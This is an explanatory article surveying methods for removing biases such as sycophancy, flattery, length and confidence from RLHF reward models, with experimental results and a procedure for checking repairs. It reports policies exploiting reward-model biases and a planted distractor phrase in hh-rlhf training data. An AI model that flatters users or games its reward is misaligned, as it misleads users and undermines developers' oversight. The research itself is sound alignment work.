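|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus 30% ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus 30% ties with very different irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The runs with ties had more training data, but both kinds of tie added the same amount, and the ties with contrasting details worked better. In a related test with neural networks, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy on reversed data at about 25%. Accuracy reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

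The labels on the ordinary hotel pairs were always correct. Flattery is harder to remove, because the votes themselves favour it and keep pulling the bonus back up. Suppose the votes imply HUMAINE's bonus of 0.113 per standard deviation of flattery, and 30% of the pairs are ties. If the bonus is small and flattery is unrelated to the other features, the reward model settles at roughly

bonus = 0.113 × 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3d²)

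where d is the typical difference in flattery between two tied answers, in standard deviations. The bonus falls to 0.079 if d is 1, and to 0.042 if d is 2. Ties shrink the distractor but don't eliminate it.

The main difficulty is finding answers that really are equally good. The ties that HUMAINE participants declared are unsuitable because if a flattering answer tied with a more useful one, training on that tie would teach the reward model to let flattery make up for being less useful. The ties have to come from edited pairs or from a careful judge of goal achievement. But tie training can reduce the weight even on features nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers differ in them.

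### Splitting the reward model's representation

A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits this representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Its reward model, CausalRM, computes the score from the causal part alone. A second output is trained to predict the votes from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must also be able to reproduce the original list, which makes the model less likely to discard information.

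To test CausalRM, the researchers planted a distractor in hh-rlhf by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones, then trained reward models on the altered data. In the test pairs, the phrase appeared in 30% of both chosen and rejected answers. A standard reward model was right on 59.2% of these pairs, 11.4 percentage points less than one trained on clean data. CausalRM was right on 70.6%, a drop of only 1.7 points. Policies trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of questions correctly on the main mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for policies trained with a standard reward model.

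It isn't clear why CausalRM ignored the phrase. In training pairs where only one answer contained it, that answer was chosen 94% of the time, so the phrase predicted votes very well. The training objective favours keeping such predictors in the causal part and out of the non-causal part. A further penalty on the amount of information in the causal part may have kept the phrase out, but the objective doesn't distinguish a feature that helps users from one that only wins their votes. If flattery sways voters, it is a cause of their votes, and a reward model that kept it would still meet the objective.

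Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, name the unwanted feature in advance. A second network tries to predict this feature, such as which answer is longer, from the reward model's representation, and training penalises the reward model for making the feature predictable. The method can remove nonlinear as well as linear relationships, and the researchers report that it reduced biases towards length, sycophancy and format while improving the trained policies. But removing all information about length also removes whatever it indicates about completeness. Both methods require retraining the reward model.

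### Editing a finished reward model

A cheaper approach is to edit the representation each time the reward model scores an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect answers with and without a feature, average the representations of each group, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that stands for the feature. They then remove that direction from the representation h of every new answer:

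edited h = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far h points along p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. When α is 1, the edited representation has no component along p.

For hedging, one group of answers began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other stated the same thing directly. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%. The edit reduced this drop in all five models, which still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly.

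The edit also reduced length bias, including in reward models that were biased against long answers, the reverse of the usual bias. Several newer models picked the right answer to a maths problem less often when it was long than when it was short, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length in the training data. Removing the length direction narrowed this gap, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

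The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that each reward model otherwise got right. The five models then preferred the answer that agreed with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also making the models less likely to prefer answers that agreed with users who were right, or causing other harm. A stock compliment might be easier to remove, because recognising it doesn't require knowing whether the user is right.

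In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edit individual neurons instead. They look for neurons whose activity varies with any of five countable features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and words shared with the prompt. Their method, CIRM, holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. The table compares CIRM with two length corrections on RM-Bench, for the reward model FsfairX. In RM-Bench's "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

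| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Subtracting the reward predicted from length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |

Length calibration, which subtracts the reward predicted by length, reversed the bias, so FsfairX favoured plain answers. CIRM barely changed the bias. It did slightly better on a smaller reward model, GRM, raising hard accuracy from 45.7% to 47.6%.

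Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label answers for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Applying CIRM to GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, raised the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, about the same as with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The average length of the policy's answers barely changed, going from 2,193 to 2,201 characters. CIRM seems to have improved the labels without much effect on answer length.

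### Scoring answers against a rubric

All these methods have to find the unwanted feature inside a reward model. A rubric-based reward instead gives each feature a visible weight. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. The researchers estimated the starting weights from language models' rankings of answers, then changed the weights they wanted to correct.

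To score sycophancy, the grader compares the original answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the original answer was sycophantic. This is a better test than checking only whether the answer agrees with the user, since a model that would have said the same thing anyway isn't deferring.

The weights estimated from rankings by one model, Gemma 3 12B, rewarded sycophancy, although the constitution that guided those rankings discourages it. The researchers could see this because the weight on sycophancy was positive, and they could replace that weight with a penalty. With an ordinary reward model, a developer would have needed a separate experiment to discover the problem.

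They then selected the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set of candidates and trained three models to imitate the selected answers. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Heavier penalties substantially reduced the difference in ratings for all three models, even for arguments, which hadn't appeared in training. Some difference remained, partly because of grading errors. When the penalty is large, a sycophantic answer can get the highest score if the grader misses the sycophancy.

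A rubric also limits how much bias a reward can pick up from its labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered labels on job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned much of this bias, but those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, because no criterion recorded which gender a recommendation favoured.

The rubric requires many scores for each answer, and training could still exploit behaviours it omits. Changing one weight can also affect other behaviour. When the researchers increased the weight on helpfulness, some models' answers became more politically liberal. They did not train a policy by reinforcement learning against the rubric, which would test any weaknesses in the scoring more severely.

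### Penalising length during training

A developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract a penalty during training. Lamparth and colleagues tested this with length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found a preference for triple spaces, using

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

They trained four policies for 600 steps at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

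| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

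TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its TriviaQA answer is right. The fifth row shows the chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean stated confidence is uninformative.

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the policy was also less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident, and its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty caused none of them. The changes at λ = 4 were in the same direction but near the limit of what four runs can detect. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned a correct answer, didn't change significantly.

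Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution. Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, and hedging takes words, so a length penalty gives the policy another reason to stop hedging. However, they didn't test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that came from lower accuracy. The penalty may mainly have removed useful text, which would make this closer to an excessive repair than a shifted one. They also didn't check whether the policy refused more often.

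There was also little length bias to correct. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, partly because answers during training couldn't exceed 256 tokens. At λ = 8, the policy's answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's, and so 34 shorter than without the penalty. Cutting those 34 tokens earned 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.52 the same reward model gave for adding hallucinated details. The experiment shows the damage a heavy penalty can do, but it used only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it can't show how often a moderate penalty does the same.

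A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy, because telling someone they behaved badly usually takes more explanation than siding with them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the writer to be at fault. Answers that took the writer's side were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the post.

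### How the pressure shifts

Removing one distractor can increase another even if the two are unrelated. The earlier best-of-16 calculation used weights of 0.247 for goal achievement and 0.113 for sycophancy. With an added independent bonus of 0.10 for confidence, the selected answers are 1.51 standard deviations higher in goal achievement, 0.69 in sycophancy and 0.61 in confidence. Removing the sycophancy bonus completely raises goal achievement to 1.64 and lowers sycophancy to 0, but it also raises confidence to 0.66. This happens because the developer still keeps one answer in 16, and the choice now depends more on the remaining features.

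The shift can be much larger when features are correlated. To study this, Lamparth and colleagues define a standard repair, the projection:

repaired reward = reward − g × feature

Here g is the feature's coefficient in a linear regression of the reward on all the listed features, fitted to a fixed set of test answers. On those answers, the repaired reward has a coefficient of exactly zero for the removed feature and unchanged coefficients for the others, so a check on the same answers will always show that the repair worked.

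The policy, however, writes its own answers, in which the features may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing policies trained before and after it:

| Goal achievement | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

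They use "true reward" where the table has goal achievement. Their definition counts a change in either direction, so a length repair that also made answers less sycophantic would be a "contaminated" success. Developers would presumably welcome the drop in sycophancy, so they should report the direction of each change as well as the label.

### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, and only accuracy matters. The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the projection removes length and leaves confidence plus accuracy. A developer then uses the repaired reward with four different starting models.

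Length may be correlated with confidence and accuracy in each starting model's own answers. Removing the reward for length changes each of the other features by the negative of its correlation with length if the features are normally distributed, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated with each other, and β is 1.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
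|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are less confident and more accurate, perhaps because they include caveats and show their working. The reward for length encouraged both, and removing it makes the policy more confident and less accurate.

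The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is also the same, even if it uses the true quality of every test answer. The developer therefore can't use such a score to predict which outcome will occur. Lamparth and colleagues' proof uses this argument, though some signs are changed here to match their experiment. Adding more test answers or more features doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy's answers.

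The proof assumes that the test answers differ from the starting model's own, as they do in most benchmarks. If the test set instead consists of the starting model's answers and β is known, a developer can weight each answer by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the ideal policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Test accuracy also does not measure the size of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order, but the effect on the policy is the same as doubling β, so the policy moves less from its starting point. A feature may then decline only because training had less effect overall.

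Test scores are still somewhat informative. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with the quality of best-of-n answers and 0.61 with the quality of policies trained by reinforcement learning. Benchmarks are therefore useful for discarding poor reward models, but a good score doesn't prove that a particular repair worked.

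### What published repairs have shown

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published repairs by using the repaired rewards to select answers. One was the length calibration that reversed FsfairX's bias in Shinoda and colleagues' test. Across five reward models, this calibration cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in best-of-n selection, the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. One reward model went from mildly favouring longer answers (0.088) to clearly favouring shorter ones (−0.228). Another selected correct answers to maths problems 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

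The other repair, Fein and colleagues' projection, brought the within-prompt correlations closer to zero and improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, answers chosen after the repair won only 46.2% of comparisons with answers chosen before it. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were comparing their own method with a competitor's.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases and found that none gave the evidence needed to certify success. In five, goal achievement fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the tests just described. Another twelve showed that the policy's answers had improved but didn't report a stated set of untargeted features. The remaining 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers had improved. None measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature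 that rose in the length experiment.

Some of the 30 repairs may have worked perfectly, but their results would look the same if the repair had made another distractor worse. Most of the repairs predate the proposed standard.

### A procedure for checking a repair

Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations amount to the following procedure:

1. Before training, choose a measure of goal achievement that doesn't depend on the reward model. List the untargeted features to track, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
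2. From the same starting model, optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one. Best-of-n or a short run of reinforcement learning is enough. Record the standard deviation of the reward before and after the repair, to show whether its scale has changed.
3. Have both policies answer new prompts. Measure goal achievement, the targeted feature and every untargeted feature, with confidence intervals.
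4. If goal achievement fell, try removing a quarter, half and three-quarters of the feature's weight. If one of these beats the original reward, the full repair was too strong.
5. Repeat the test from a second starting model of a different family. If people's votes and a language model's labels are both available, also fit the repair to each and compare the results.

A repair aimed at sycophancy would count as a success if, for example, flattery fell by 0.5 standard deviations, goal achievement rose by 0.1, and any changes in length and confidence were within their margins of error. If confidence also rose by 0.3, the repair might still be worth using, but confidence would be the next thing to fix.

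A developer who tests only 50 answers could miss a large shift in confidence and conclude that the repair had no side effects. It's better to decide beforehand how large a shift would matter and to collect enough answers to detect it.

Even a careful check covers only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure can shift to a feature nobody measured, so a developer can claim at most that no substitution occurred among the measured features. The comparison also uses averages, which might not change if half of the answers became more confident and the other half less. Searches like Wang and colleagues' can suggest features to add, and people can read a sample of the new policy's answers for anything unexpected.

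### When to leave a feature in

Sometimes a feature should keep some of its weight, and Fein and colleagues' results for confidence show the risk of removing too much. They added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. The table shows how strongly that choice correlated with whether the reward model could identify the correct answer on its own. A higher number means that the reward model's preference for confidence was better justified.

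| Reward model | Nothing removed | Half removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Removing the whole direction can help one reward model and harm another. It doubled the correlation for the first model but eliminated most of it for the other two, whose preference for confidence was already more informative.

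Similarly, suppose a reward model adds 0.10 for each standard deviation of length, but a regression on goal achievement suggests that the extra detail is worth only 0.04. Removing 60% of the bonus would leave the deserved part, whereas removing all of it would make the reward model undervalue detail. If the judge of goal achievement also favours long answers, the regression would overstate the deserved part. Where possible, measuring and rewarding completeness directly is better, because it leaves less reason to reward length.

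Agreement with the user is the hardest case, because no single weight on agreement can be correct both when the user is right about the facts and when the user is wrong. A developer needs a score that distinguishes these cases, such as a fact check or Gaebler and colleagues' comparison with answers written without the user's opinion.
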